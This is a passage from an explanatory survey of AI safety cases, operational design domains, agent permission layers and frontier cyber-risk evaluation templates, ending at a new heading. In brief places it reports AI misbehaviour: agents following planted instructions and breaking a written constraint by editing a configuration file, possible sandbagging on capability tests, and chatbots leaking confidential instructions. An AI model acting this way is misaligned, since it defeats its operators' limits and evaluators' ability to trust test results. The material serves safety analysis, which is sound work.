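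Independent review is supposed to provide that authority. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, which shows that separation from the manufacturer is not enough. A reviewer also needs time to read the evidence, the expertise to challenge it and the power to withhold approval. Paying the reviewer to find faults, or asking a separate team to argue against the safety case, would address Leveson's objection more directly than asking another company to confirm the original argument.

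The third reply is to write the safety case earlier and keep updating it. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that only approve decisions already made, and cite an older criticism of "shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that nobody consults after approval. The Nimrod's safety case was written decades after the aircraft was designed, when admitting a serious flaw would have meant grounding or rebuilding a working fleet. During development, an engineer who finds a hot pipe near fuel can still move the pipe. Continued updating also allows engineers to revise the argument when events in operation contradict it, as when Waymo's taxis kept entering closed lanes after corrections that should have stopped them.

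### Testing the method itself

These replies are plausible, but there is little direct evidence that they work. Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill examined the question for NASA in *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also cover other properties, such as security. They surveyed more than 50 sources, interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners, and reviewed the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits. Much of the support came from professional experience rather than controlled comparisons. This experience is some evidence, particularly when people in different industries report the same benefit, but practitioners who have spent years on a method are not neutral judges of it.

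Some completed safety cases also contain bad reasoning. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues surveyed real safety arguments in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006) and found enough recurring errors to classify them. Their work suggests that writing an argument down does not by itself remove its errors. Writing it down does have a more modest benefit, since outsiders could find these errors only because someone had written the arguments down.

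Accident records are unlikely to show whether safety cases make systems safer. Industries often adopted safety cases after a disaster, along with new laws, new inspectors and more money for safety, so any of these changes could have caused a later fall in accidents. Serious accidents are also rare, so a researcher comparing companies with and without safety cases would have too few to draw reliable conclusions, the same problem a company has when it counts deaths per mile.

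An experiment with planted hazards would be much easier. Researchers could give teams of engineers the same design with one serious hazard hidden in it, then ask half the teams to prepare a safety case and the other half to use an ordinary hazard analysis. If 80% of the first group and 60% of the second found the hazard, about 80 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group writing a counter-case would also test Leveson's proposal. The experiment would show whether the method helps engineers notice a danger while they can still remove it, though it would not measure accidents.

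## Can an operational design domain be defined for general-purpose AI?

Engineers can define an ODD for a product that uses a general-purpose model, such as a tool that drafts hospital letters, but nobody has shown how to define a useful one for the model itself. The maker of a large language model doesn't know whether the next user will ask for a poem or a drug dose. Even for a single product, some of the limits that matter most to safety can't be reliably checked by any program.

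### An operating envelope for AI

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) makes the most direct attempt to extend the ODD to AI in general. She objects that most AI audits measure general properties of a model without considering where and how people will use it. She calls evaluating the safety of a general-purpose model "intractable" without a defined operating envelope, because the model has so many possible uses, each with its own risks. The severity of an error also depends on the use. A wrong date is harmless in a poem about Napoleon but dangerous in a letter that tells a patient when to stop taking a blood thinner.

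Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation, in which regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements. No standard procedure exists for approving a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She thinks insisting on first evaluating a general-purpose model for every conceivable task would be just as unproductive, and that developers should instead assess the risks of each intended use separately. A bank's chatbot and a hospital's letter-writing tool would then need different assessments even if they ran on the same model.

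The comparison with aircraft approval works better for the procedure than for the product being approved. An approved airliner remains a machine for carrying passengers, but a language model that a hospital has approved for writing letters may still be able to write malware. The approval means little unless something restricts the model to the approved use.

Khlaaf also separates safety from alignment, the aim of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match human values. She treats alignment as a requirement for what the system should do, while safety concerns the harm it could cause even when it does that. For example, a self-driving car may have to move into the correct lane before a turn. A matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Similarly, a tool that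 writes short letters because the hospital asked for them could harm a patient by leaving out a warning.

Her ODD has five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health, law, finance |
| Users | People who operate, supervise or provide data for the system, or whom it affects | End user, data subject, human reviewer |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Training data, source code, interface, maintenance |
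| Protected characteristics | Traits that may expose people to unequal harm | Race, age, disability, language |
| Assets | What an organisation could lose or expose | Data, computing power, money, staff |

The second category includes nine possible roles for a "human in the loop", such as correcting errors or being accountable for the result. Khlaaf lists them separately because developers often mention one without explaining what that person is supposed to do.

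### From a category to a risk index

To use the categories, assessors choose an application and look for hazards that could arise from combinations of the other entries. One of Khlaaf's examples is a program that classifies images of possible skin cancer. Her entry follows a chain of causes:

1. The training data do not adequately represent some groups of patients.
2. Someone uses the program on a patient who is not white.
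3. The program becomes more likely to miss a cancer or classify it as benign.

The entry also records the application (human health), the person involved (the end user), the vector (training data), the protected characteristic (race) and the asset (data). Its risk index is 2B, which means the harm is critical and probable. Severity runs from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (the mildest harm), and frequency runs from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

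Developers then add a mitigation and recalculate the index. If they trained the program on many more images of darker skin, and tests showed that such errors had become remote, the entry would move from 2B to 2D. The severity would stay the same because a missed cancer would be just as harmful.

Assessors could dispute both the number and the letter in the index. Khlaaf's scale puts death in category 1, and a missed skin cancer can kill, so another assessor could argue for 1B. The letter depends on an estimate of likelihood, which she leaves outside the scope of her report because estimating how often AI systems fail is an unsolved problem. The index can help a team decide which hazards to deal with first, but it doesn't measure the risk.

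The categories also produce far too many combinations to work through exhaustively. Khlaaf lists 16 kinds of people (seven kinds of user and nine roles for a human in the loop), 19 protected characteristics and seven kinds of asset, which give 16 × 19 × 7 = 2,128 combinations for one application, without counting the vectors. The categories are more useful as prompts. For instance, a team reading them might remember to consider the people who label the training data.

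Like these categories, a vehicle's ODD helps engineers find hazards, but it also sets a boundary that the vehicle can check while driving. Most of the categories cannot do this. "Rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour" separates permitted conditions from forbidden ones in a way that "race" or "training data" does not. Application and users come closest to a boundary, since a hospital can allow an AI system to be used only for letters or only by doctors. The remaining categories mainly describe where harm starts, who suffers it and what an organisation might lose.

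Unlike a limit on road conditions, an ODD boundary based on a protected characteristic would also exclude a group of people from the service. Engineers could exclude patients with darker skin from the cancer program's ODD, just as they exclude ice from a taxi's. The program would then stop missing cancers in those patients, but only because it no longer served them. Whether those patients would be better off depends on what care they would receive instead.

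### A model that drafts discharge letters

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft the letter that a patient's family doctor receives when the patient goes home. A hospital doctor presses a button in the record system, the software sends the patient's record to the model, and the doctor edits and signs the draft. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (Rodrigues and Lopes, 2025) tested five models on a similar task. A clinical expert found the proprietary models' summaries useful, but the problems included invented statements and missing information. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models, but these two kinds of error are still the obvious hazards to consider first.

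Khlaaf's categories suggest the following limits for this invented system.

| Category | Limit | How the hospital can apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The model drafts only discharge letters | Software, if staff have a button and no chat box |
| Application | It serves only adults leaving the medical wards | Software, using the age and ward in the record |
| Users | Only a doctor treating the patient can request and sign a letter | Software, through logins |
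| Users | The doctor compares the draft with the record before signing | Policy only |
| Vector | The model receives this patient's record and no other | Software |
| Vector | Every drug and dose matches the prescribing record | Software, if the record stores them as codes |
| Vector | The letter omits nothing that the family doctor needs | No reliable check |
| Protected characteristics | Letters are equally accurate for patients who speak little English | No check on a single letter, though an audit can compare groups |
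| Assets | Patient data go only to approved servers | Software, on the hospital's own network |
| Assets | The supplier does not train other models on the data | Policy only, through a contract |

Software can control who uses the tool and which record the model receives, but the content of the letter is much harder to control. A program can compare two lists of drugs, but deciding whether something important is missing takes clinical judgement. A program that could do this reliably could probably write the letter itself. Guards for a vehicle's learned sensors have the same limitation.

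The hospital therefore depends on the doctor's review, which it can require but has little way to verify. Software can log that a draft was open for 40 seconds, but not that the doctor compared it with the patient's record. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

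Suppose the hospital sends 200 letters a day and the model makes a serious error in 1% of its drafts. If doctors catch 90% of these errors, one bad letter goes out every five days. If months of good drafts make doctors less careful and they catch only half, one goes out every day, even though the model and the written limits haven't changed. A better model would make fewer errors, but doctors might also check its drafts less carefully.

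The categories also make it easy to overlook how the model gets its information. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports results under several conditions:

| Source of information | Accuracy | High-risk errors |
|---|---|---|
| The model's memory | 73.5% | 12.0% |
| Clean evidence supplied with the question | 94.1% | 2.6% |
| Documents that software retrieved | 76.0% | 9.6% |
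| Documents from a more elaborate, agent-based search | 78.1% | 10.3% |

These rates concern answers to questions rather than letters, but they show why a hospital has to specify this condition. If the hospital tests the tool with tidy records and later connects it to a search of the whole archive, the tool will be operating outside its tested conditions, even if the application, users and model stay the same. Khlaaf's vector category includes input data, but the hospital's ODD would have to describe that data about as precisely as a taxi's ODD describes rain.

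The last two rows also show that the more accurate arrangement can make slightly more dangerous errors, so setting a minimum overall accuracy is not enough. A guard based on the model's confidence would not help much either, because when the model answered from memory, its average confidence was 94.9% for correct answers and 87.8% for high-risk errors.

### Dangers that come before any use

All of this assumes that someone has chosen a use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain why that is not always the right starting point. Downstream safety is their term for the safety of a system in its context of use, which covers the hospital's letters and most of traditional safety engineering. Upstream safety concerns a model's general capabilities, such as an ability to help someone make a bomb or to evade human control. Developers generally assess these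 capabilities without a particular application in mind.

The hospital's ODD offers little protection against upstream dangers because it restricts only the hospital's staff, and other people can use the same model elsewhere. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the hospital's button or logins. Khlaaf's categories could cover such a theft, since they include the trained model and its owner. But her method starts with an application, and the thief could choose any application.

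A narrow product can still block one route to a danger from its underlying model. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a medical advice system does not need to query its language model for instructions on making chemical weapons, and should be unable to do so. The model's developer must address the other routes, for instance by arguing that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

McDermid and colleagues find that context still matters upstream. They examine an early version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. They consider these capabilities closer to what aircraft engineers call a particular risk, a single failure with far-reaching consequences, and do not class them as hazards or failure modes. The standard example of a particular risk is an engine that bursts and cuts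 power, hydraulic and fuel lines together. Whether a capability causes harm depends on its use. For example, a model that can acquire computing resources for itself might use them to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer.

This argument is weaker for biological weapons. If the public has access to a model that can help make one, a single malicious user may be enough to cause the harm, so the developer has to plan for the worst context rather than a typical one.

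#### How the two connect

McDermid and colleagues want upstream tests to produce information that downstream engineers can use. They base their approach on HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry in which engineers use standard prompts to consider how each flow in a plant could deviate from the design. The same prompts work for a discharge letter, as these invented examples show.

| Prompt | In a chemical plant | In a discharge letter |
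|---|---|---|
| Omission | No coolant flows | The letter leaves out a drug allergy |
| Commission | Coolant flows when it should not | The letter adds a diagnosis the patient never had |
| Too much | The pressure is too high | The letter gives ten times the correct dose |
| Other than | The wrong substance flows | The letter describes another patient |

For general-purpose AI, the developer would supply broader "deviation classes", general ways the model tends to go wrong, and deployers would work out what each could mean in their system. One class is distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For a car, deployers might ask whether the differences between French and German roads could lead it into an unsafe path. The hospital might ask whether a model trained mostly on American records will misread British drug names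 and units.

McDermid and colleagues admit that the idea is speculative. Engineers can easily tell when the flow in a pipe deviates from its design, but it is harder to say what a chatbot's answer deviates from. Experience with simpler components is also discouraging. The car industry has a procedure for analysing a part before anyone knows which vehicle will contain it. One of the three researchers advised on an electric motor that could drive the rear wheels alone or all four, in a few different arrangements. Analysing every possible use proved more complex than analysing one actual design. The task would be harder for a language model because nobody can list all its uses.

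Their sketch of a complete safety case has separate modules for the system in its context and for the general-purpose model. The hospital would write the first and rely on the developer for the second, which would cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards. If the developer replaced the model, part of the hospital's argument would refer to a model it no longer used.

They would divide regulation in a similar way. A maritime regulator would assess an AI system that plans ships' voyages, and a national AI regulator would handle dangers that cross sectors, such as a single fault that disabled the booking systems for every form of transport. They see upstream safety as contributing to downstream safety but also as important in its own right. This arrangement makes good use of existing expertise, but it works only if the specialist regulators learn how the underlying models fail.

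### Small domains with their own guards

Even when a model is limited to one product, its domain may be too varied for any single guard. For vehicles, Bloomfield and Rushby address this problem with micro-ODDs, small sets of conditions, each with its own guard.

They say engineers can use conventional methods to verify a simple backup guard, such as a radar that triggers the emergency brake, but the guard may intervene too often, too late or too crudely. It suits dense traffic better than a fast road, where a guard needs to look further ahead. The proposed car would therefore have several guards. In traffic it would use radar and emergency braking, and on a fast road it would use cameras and conventional image processing, and slow down when needed. A detector would recognise the current micro-ODD and select the matching guard.

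Each guard has less to do, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. But the detector becomes critical, because a car that mistakes a fast road for a traffic jam will use a guard designed for traffic jams. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector could conceivably work without AI, since recognising the type of situation seems fairly simple.

A hospital could adapt the idea by using coded fields in the patient's record to sort letters into small domains. If the patient takes a blood thinner, the software could block any letter that did not state the drug, the dose and the date of the next blood test. If the patient's drugs had not changed, it could compare the drug lists from before and after the stay. If a letter fitted none of the domains, a doctor would write it without the model. These checks do not depend on the language model, but they miss anything the record does not store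 as a code.

Bloomfield and Rushby reach much the same conclusion as Khlaaf about language models in general. Engineers can identify the hazards of a system with a specific function and build guards against them. But for a general-purpose model on its own, Bloomfield and Rushby consider it "impossible to provide assurance without knowing the application context". For example, when a user asks for an essay to be rewritten, a guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker improving their English from a student disguising plagiarism.

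They also prefer guards outside the model to guardrails within it. If one model both interprets a request and judges whether it is safe, a single misunderstanding can make both steps fail, just as fog can disable both a sensor and its guard. They accept that internal guardrails may help, but they do not accept that anyone can assure the benefit. They want developers to provide interfaces that let the builders of each application add their own guards.

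Part of their case against language models looks dated. They say these models have no explicit model of the world and so expect them to fail often, but progress since their 2025 revision has made this harder to defend. Their conclusion about context does not depend on that claim, because even a perfect reasoner cannot always infer from a text what somebody plans to do with it.

Better average performance also doesn't resolve their concern about rare faults. They cite safety engineer Philip Koopman's example of two systems that each have one serious failure per million demands. The first system's failures come from 100 different faults, while the second's come from 100,000 faults, each a thousand times rarer. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. Correcting every observed fault would then make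 the first system much safer but hardly change the second. If general-purpose models resemble the second system, a narrower domain might help by reducing the variety of situations in which a rare fault can appear.

### Agents and their permissions

An AI agent is a system in which a model acts through tools, for example by editing files, sending messages or directing a robot. The agent's permissions form part of its ODD. A company can specify which tools and files the agent may use and how much it may spend, and ordinary software can enforce these limits without analyzing the agent's reasoning.

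Written instructions are a much weaker boundary. *OffTopicEval* (2025) gave models a specific purpose and tested whether they accepted suitable requests and refused others. The best of 20 open-weight models scored about 80%, and the weakest about 24%. Newer models may well do better. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes a similar problem in a coding agent, which violated an explicit written constraint and changed a configuration file, after which the system failed to start. Making the file read-only for the agent would have added protection beyond the instruction.

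Tool permissions and task scope define only part of a domain, because an agent can still do the wrong thing with the tools it is allowed to use. An agent with permission to delete temporary files can delete the wrong files, just as a taxi with permission to use freeways can enter a closed lane. *SABER* (2026) tested coding agents in working software projects and classified the causes of harmful runs. The agent misunderstood the task in 47.7% of these runs, followed instructions planted in its input in 25.4%, and complied with a harmful operation in 25.1%.

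#### Three layers of contracts

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, propose a more complete one. They divide the safety of an agent into contracts, each of which guarantees something provided that its assumptions hold. Their example is a robot in a care home. A caregiver tells it to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before 3 p.m., check on the residents, bring water if necessary and not disturb anyone's rest. A language model turns this into a plan, which passes through three layers:

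- The user layer checks the plan before the robot observes its surroundings. It rejects a plan that sends the robot into rooms during rest hours or through a bathroom with its cameras on.
- The operational layer compares current conditions with the ODD. It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit for a dim corridor.
- The functional layer controls the robot's movements. It stops the robot when a resident comes too close and limits the force of its arm.

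Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption. For instance, the operational layer can assume that the plan includes only rooms the caregiver is authorised to send the robot to.

Much like a vehicle's ODD, the robot's covers physical conditions, what its sensors can perceive, and circumstances such as the time of day. Bensalem and colleagues add rules about who may authorise what, and social norms such as privacy. They also define an "autonomy envelope" for use inside the ODD, which specifies how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. The envelope can shrink when conditions get worse. Unlike Khlaaf's categories, this domain has a boundary that software checks while the system is running.

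They argue that at least three layers are necessary because the information to be checked becomes available at different times. Software can check the caregiver's authority before the robot moves, but it can check the state of Room 15 only after an observation, and the force of the arm only during the movement. This argument is convincing for a robot. A coding agent has no arm, so its third layer would have to check something else, such as each command before it runs. The design also covers only single agents. Its user layer checks a human's request but cannot verify messages from other agents.

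#### The probability bound

Let p_U, p_O and p_F be the probabilities that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees during a task. The task is safe if all three do. The probability that at least one fails cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities of failure, so:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p_U) + (1 − p_O) + (1 − p_F)] = p_U + p_O + p_F − 2

Bensalem and colleagues use 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 as illustrative values. The probabilities of failure add up to 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.23, so at least 77% of tasks are safe. The bound holds even if the layers fail together, which matters when more than one layer uses the same language model.

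Engineers can get an exact figure if they know how well each layer performs on the tasks that passed the earlier ones:

P(safe) = p_U × p_O|U × p_F|OU

Here p_O|U is the probability that the operational layer keeps its guarantee when the user layer has kept its own, and p_F|OU is the probability that the functional layer keeps its guarantee when both earlier layers have kept theirs. If the user layer removes many of the difficult plans, these probabilities may be higher than those for each layer taken separately. If they are 0.94 and 0.96, the probability that all three layers keep their guarantees is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%.

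The paper also offers an intermediate formula, which adds to the first bound the probabilities that two layers fail together. The result is a maximum, but the paper presents it as another minimum. The paper's example shows the mistake, since the formula gives 83.0% and the full calculation from the same assumptions gives 82.6%. A safety case that used the formula as a minimum would overstate the guaranteed level of safety.

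The first bound still shows the effect of a weak layer. If poor sensors reduce the operational layer's probability from 0.90 to 0.75, the minimum falls from 77% to 62%. Raising both of the other layers to 0.99 brings it back only to 73%. The minimum cannot exceed the weakest layer's probability.

A guarantee of 77% would be far too low for a care home, because at 20 tasks a day it would allow more than four unsafe ones on average. Guaranteeing no more than one unsafe task in 1,000 would require the three failure probabilities to total at most 0.001, or about 1 in 3,000 for each layer. By the 3/n rule, engineers would need about 9,000 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident of that figure for any one layer.

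Even this assumes that the tasks are independent and alike. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier ones, and the same instruction can produce different plans, so the usual statistics do not apply directly. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating these probabilities as an open problem and describe their bounds as targets for certification, not certificates usable today. They add that engineers must re-estimate the probabilities whenever the underlying model changes. At 20 tasks a day, one robot would need 450 days to complete 9,000 tasks, and its developer would probably have replaced the language model by then.

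## What do safety case templates for general-purpose AI look like?

Early safety cases for general-purpose AI avoided the need to define an operational design domain (ODD) by arguing that the model couldn't perform a given dangerous task in any setting. This inability argument works only while the model lacks the ability. Later frameworks from Australia and Britain make the context of use part of the argument again.

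### The proposals of 2024

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four types. It illustrates these types with the example of a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
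| Control | The robber is in jail | It could not cause one under the restrictions in place |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It could cause one, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | The head of the security service vouches for the diamond | A credible AI adviser judges that it is safe |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as their models improved. They rated tests of dangerous capabilities, the usual evidence for inability, as practical and potentially strong. But they said these tests cannot support a safety case for very capable models, because an AI that could automate half of a large economy's intellectual work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

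They also proposed a sequence of steps. Developers first describe everything they want to deploy, including the models, ordinary software and staff, and specify the outcomes they must prevent. They then justify their assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights. Finally, they divide the system into parts and assess each part alone and in combination with the others, because parts could do things together that none can do alone. For example, one agent might only be able to write programs and another only to run them, but together they could do both.

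Later that year, Buhl and colleagues described the finished document, which consists of a scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their sketch of a case for a model open to anyone with a free online account, the scope includes an expiry condition. The argument allows for some further training and for a year of improvements in prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and use tools). Once improvements exceed this allowance, the developer has to write a new case. Like an ODD, the scope defines when the argument holds, but it specifies access, safeguards and time without restricting the model's tasks.

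The sketch's objective is a probability below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Nobody could confirm this by observation, because by the 3/n rule it would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer would have to infer the probability from expert opinion, capability tests and forecasts, but no accepted method converts a test score into a probability that small.

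### From cyber risk to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), chose a verbal objective for this reason. Their template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute, supports the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They use the CAE notation and credit the 2021 templates for autonomous systems as an influence. In simplified form, the claims are:

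- The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Novel kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
  - Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk.
    - The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in attacks on critical infrastructure.
      - It scores below a set threshold on tests of finding vulnerabilities.
      - It scores below a set threshold on tests of exploiting them.

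#### Novel attacks

Developers can list and test for only the kinds of attack that someone has already thought of. For novel attacks, the template relies on monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. This branch depends on how the company reacts, so it is not an inability argument.

Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters. Harm could spread faster than anyone can respond, particularly if the developer has published the model's weights and can't recall them. The developer also has strong incentives not to withdraw the model.

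#### Risk models

For known attacks, developers write risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. The template has seven tiers of attacker, from a novice without technical skills to a well-resourced state. The technical non-expert in the example might be a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has the same budget and one to three years of experience in cybersecurity.

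Developers have to test at least the easiest risk models, on the assumption that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a sophisticated one. This is doubtful because a specialist can correct mistakes that a data analyst can't, so a model that is useless to the analyst might still save the specialist weeks. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure covers increases in skill but not in the number or scale of attacks.

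Some attack methods are also secret, which is a defeater for any claim that the list of risk models is complete. The suggested remedy is to work with national cybersecurity authorities.

#### Proxy tasks

Testing a model on a real power station would be dangerous, so evaluators use proxy tasks that require similar skills. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model has to find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Such tasks are easy to score because the model either finds the text or doesn't.

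Choosing the threshold is harder. Suppose that non-experts with an internet search solve 10% of the tasks and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts who use the model solve 35%, the claim in the template still holds, even though their score has risen most of the way to the apprentices' level. Evaluators also have to measure how well real people perform, and volunteers in an experiment may try less hard than criminals would.

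Commercial pressure can distort the choice of tasks, since an evaluator who wants the model to be judged safe can pick tasks it does badly. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the tasks. Another defeater is that a combined score may not reflect what the model can do when it uses several skills together.

#### Drawing out the model's full ability

A low score supports an inability claim only if the model couldn't have done better. Evaluators might use poor prompts or omit a tool that an attacker would add. They should therefore try the best known prompts and tools, and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of solved tasks), until more effort brings little improvement. They can run automated tests in which the model works alone, let a person assist it, or measure how much it helps people in a controlled trial. The trial shows what novices gain from talking to the model,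 while the automated tests are closer to what an attacker could do after building an agent with it.

Defeaters remain even after a thorough search. A state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to fine-tune the model on, or someone may have found a better technique and kept it secret. The model might also deliberately underperform (sandbagging), a possibility Goemans and colleagues treated as hypothetical in 2024. Fine-tuning can expose some sandbagging but can fail if the examples are poor. Setting the threshold well below the dangerous level leaves room for some of these errors.

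It is hard to say how much room is enough. An inability claim needs an upper bound on the harm a model could do, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound.

### Models that pass the tests

The claim in the template's example no longer holds for the strongest models. In 2026, the same British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. It completed more than 85% of the institute's "Apprentice" tasks, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?*, and 73% of its expert-level tasks, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.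 In three of ten attempts, it also completed a 32-step attack that took over an entire simulated company network.

The institute's "Apprentice" label may not match the apprentice in the template, so 85% alone doesn't show that the template's threshold has been crossed. But a data analyst with access to a model that solves most expert-level tasks would very likely reach at least an apprentice's level.

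The simulated networks had no active defenders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) concludes that frontier models still can't independently complete a whole attack on a well-defended target. A developer could therefore limit its claim to well-defended targets, but the claim would then not cover poorly defended companies. It would also make the model's safety depend on other people's defences, which is the kind of context that an inability argument was supposed to make irrelevant.

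Developers may have little time to prepare a different argument. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. If a developer's best model has a quarter of the ability needed to cross the threshold, a successor would cross it in 16 months on the earlier estimate and in just over nine months on the later one. Newer models have since exceeded the faster trend.

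Buhl and colleagues had expected other arguments to eventually replace inability arguments, and warned that developers had no well-established methods for supporting the replacements.

### A classification from Australia

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, proposes a structure that doesn't depend on showing that an AI system is incapable of causing harm. It reviews 112 studies and identifies three recurring weaknesses. The studies often claimed that an AI system was no worse than an existing one without establishing whether the existing one was safe. Many did not say how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence was. At most about 10% connected their claims to monitoring after deployment.

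Lee and colleagues respond with a classification of claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns that combine them. They distinguish three types of claim.

| Claim type | What the developer asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion-based | The system is safe, or at least as safe as a named alternative | A new version is no easier to misuse than the last one |
| Constraint-based | The system is safe within stated limits | It is safe for authorised staff who enter text from internal sources |
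| Capability-based | The system is safe because it cannot do certain things | It cannot connect to the internet |

Constraint-based claims are the most similar to an ODD. In one version, the system detects that it is operating outside its tested limits and then stops, reduces its functions or hands over to a person, much as a vehicle does outside its ODD.

Capability-based claims can rely on outside restrictions, such as a blocked network connection, or on properties of the model itself, such as a trained tendency to refuse. Engineers can inspect a network connection far more easily than a tendency. The meaning of "cannot" is also broader here than in the cyber template, where Goemans and colleagues use it to mean that a model lacks an ability even without safeguards. Lee and colleagues include models that have the ability but refuse to use it. A reviewer comparing two safety cases would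 need to know which meaning each developer intended.

#### Arguments and evidence

The framework's summary lists five types of argument, each with an obvious defeater.

| Argument type | Reasoning | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each work | One cause disables several layers |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted one | The accepted one is unsafe |
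| Causal or explanatory | Engineers found the cause of a failure and removed it | The failure had a second cause |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | The estimate omits a hazard |
| Normative | The system follows a recognised standard | The standard does not cover the hazard |

The full text adds a sixth type, capability-oriented, to support claims about what a system cannot do. The types are meant to overlap. For example, an argument that a developer followed its own safety framework is both risk-based and normative. Lee and colleagues include in this argument the premise that no system following the framework poses unacceptable risks. That premise contains nearly everything the developer has to prove, and Buhl and colleagues rightly insist that a safety case must justify the framework as well as show compliance with it.

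The seven families of evidence are:

- empirical, from tests, user studies and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system misbehave
- comparative, from benchmarks against people or other systems
- model-based, from calculations or simulations of risk
- expert-derived, from structured professional judgement
- formal, from mathematical proofs that a specified property holds
- operational, from logs, incidents and audits
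- mechanistic, from analysis of how the model works internally

The classification helps a reviewer spot the wrong kind of evidence. If a developer claims that a system can't reach the internet and offers 1,000 test conversations as evidence, the reviewer can ask for an inspection of the network instead. But the reviewer can't use the classification to decide how much of the right kind of evidence is enough.

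### Four patterns for recurring problems

The first of the four patterns, discovery-driven evaluation, is for systems whose hazards emerge only during testing. Suppose testers find that a chatbot reveals confidential instructions. Engineers explain why this happens, add a filter, and then show that the remaining leak rate is below a limit. They record the discovery in the safety case and keep monitoring. This accounts well for each known hazard but doesn't show how many remain undiscovered. A fall in new discoveries is some evidence that few are left, though it could also mean that the testers have run out of ideas for new tests.

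Another pattern deals with marginal risk where there is no ground truth, meaning no correct answer against which to mark the system. Developers compare it with an accepted process, using its consistency, its performance on controlled tasks, and contests in which people or other AI systems try to make it fail. If R is the measured risk, the test is:

Δ = R(new) − R(old) ≤ δ

Here δ is the largest increase the developer will accept, and the developer must show with a stated level of confidence that Δ does not exceed δ.

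Developers use the pattern for continuous change to argue that a system remains acceptably safe after an update. The argument requires a controlled procedure for making and reversing updates, indicators that stay within set limits, and a comparison showing no statistically significant decline from the previous version or another system.

That comparison is too easy to pass. If the old version fails 10 of 1,000 safety tests and the new one fails 15, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the update passes even if it has really made failures 50% more common. A smaller test would make passing easier still. Small declines in safety can also accumulate. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate by 10%, the final rate is about 2.6 times the original, although no single comparison raised concern. Requiring Δ ≤ δ against both the latest version and a fixed early version would address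 both problems.

The last pattern is for decisions that involve several thresholds, such as limits on the probability of harm, on computing power and on autonomy. The developer has to say in advance how it will combine them and which takes priority if they conflict. Otherwise it could wait for the results and then choose a rule that lets its system pass. For example, if a tool that drafts hospital letters makes very few omissions, the average of its two error rates might look acceptable even though it invents a dangerous number of diagnoses.

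### An AI reviewer for government tenders

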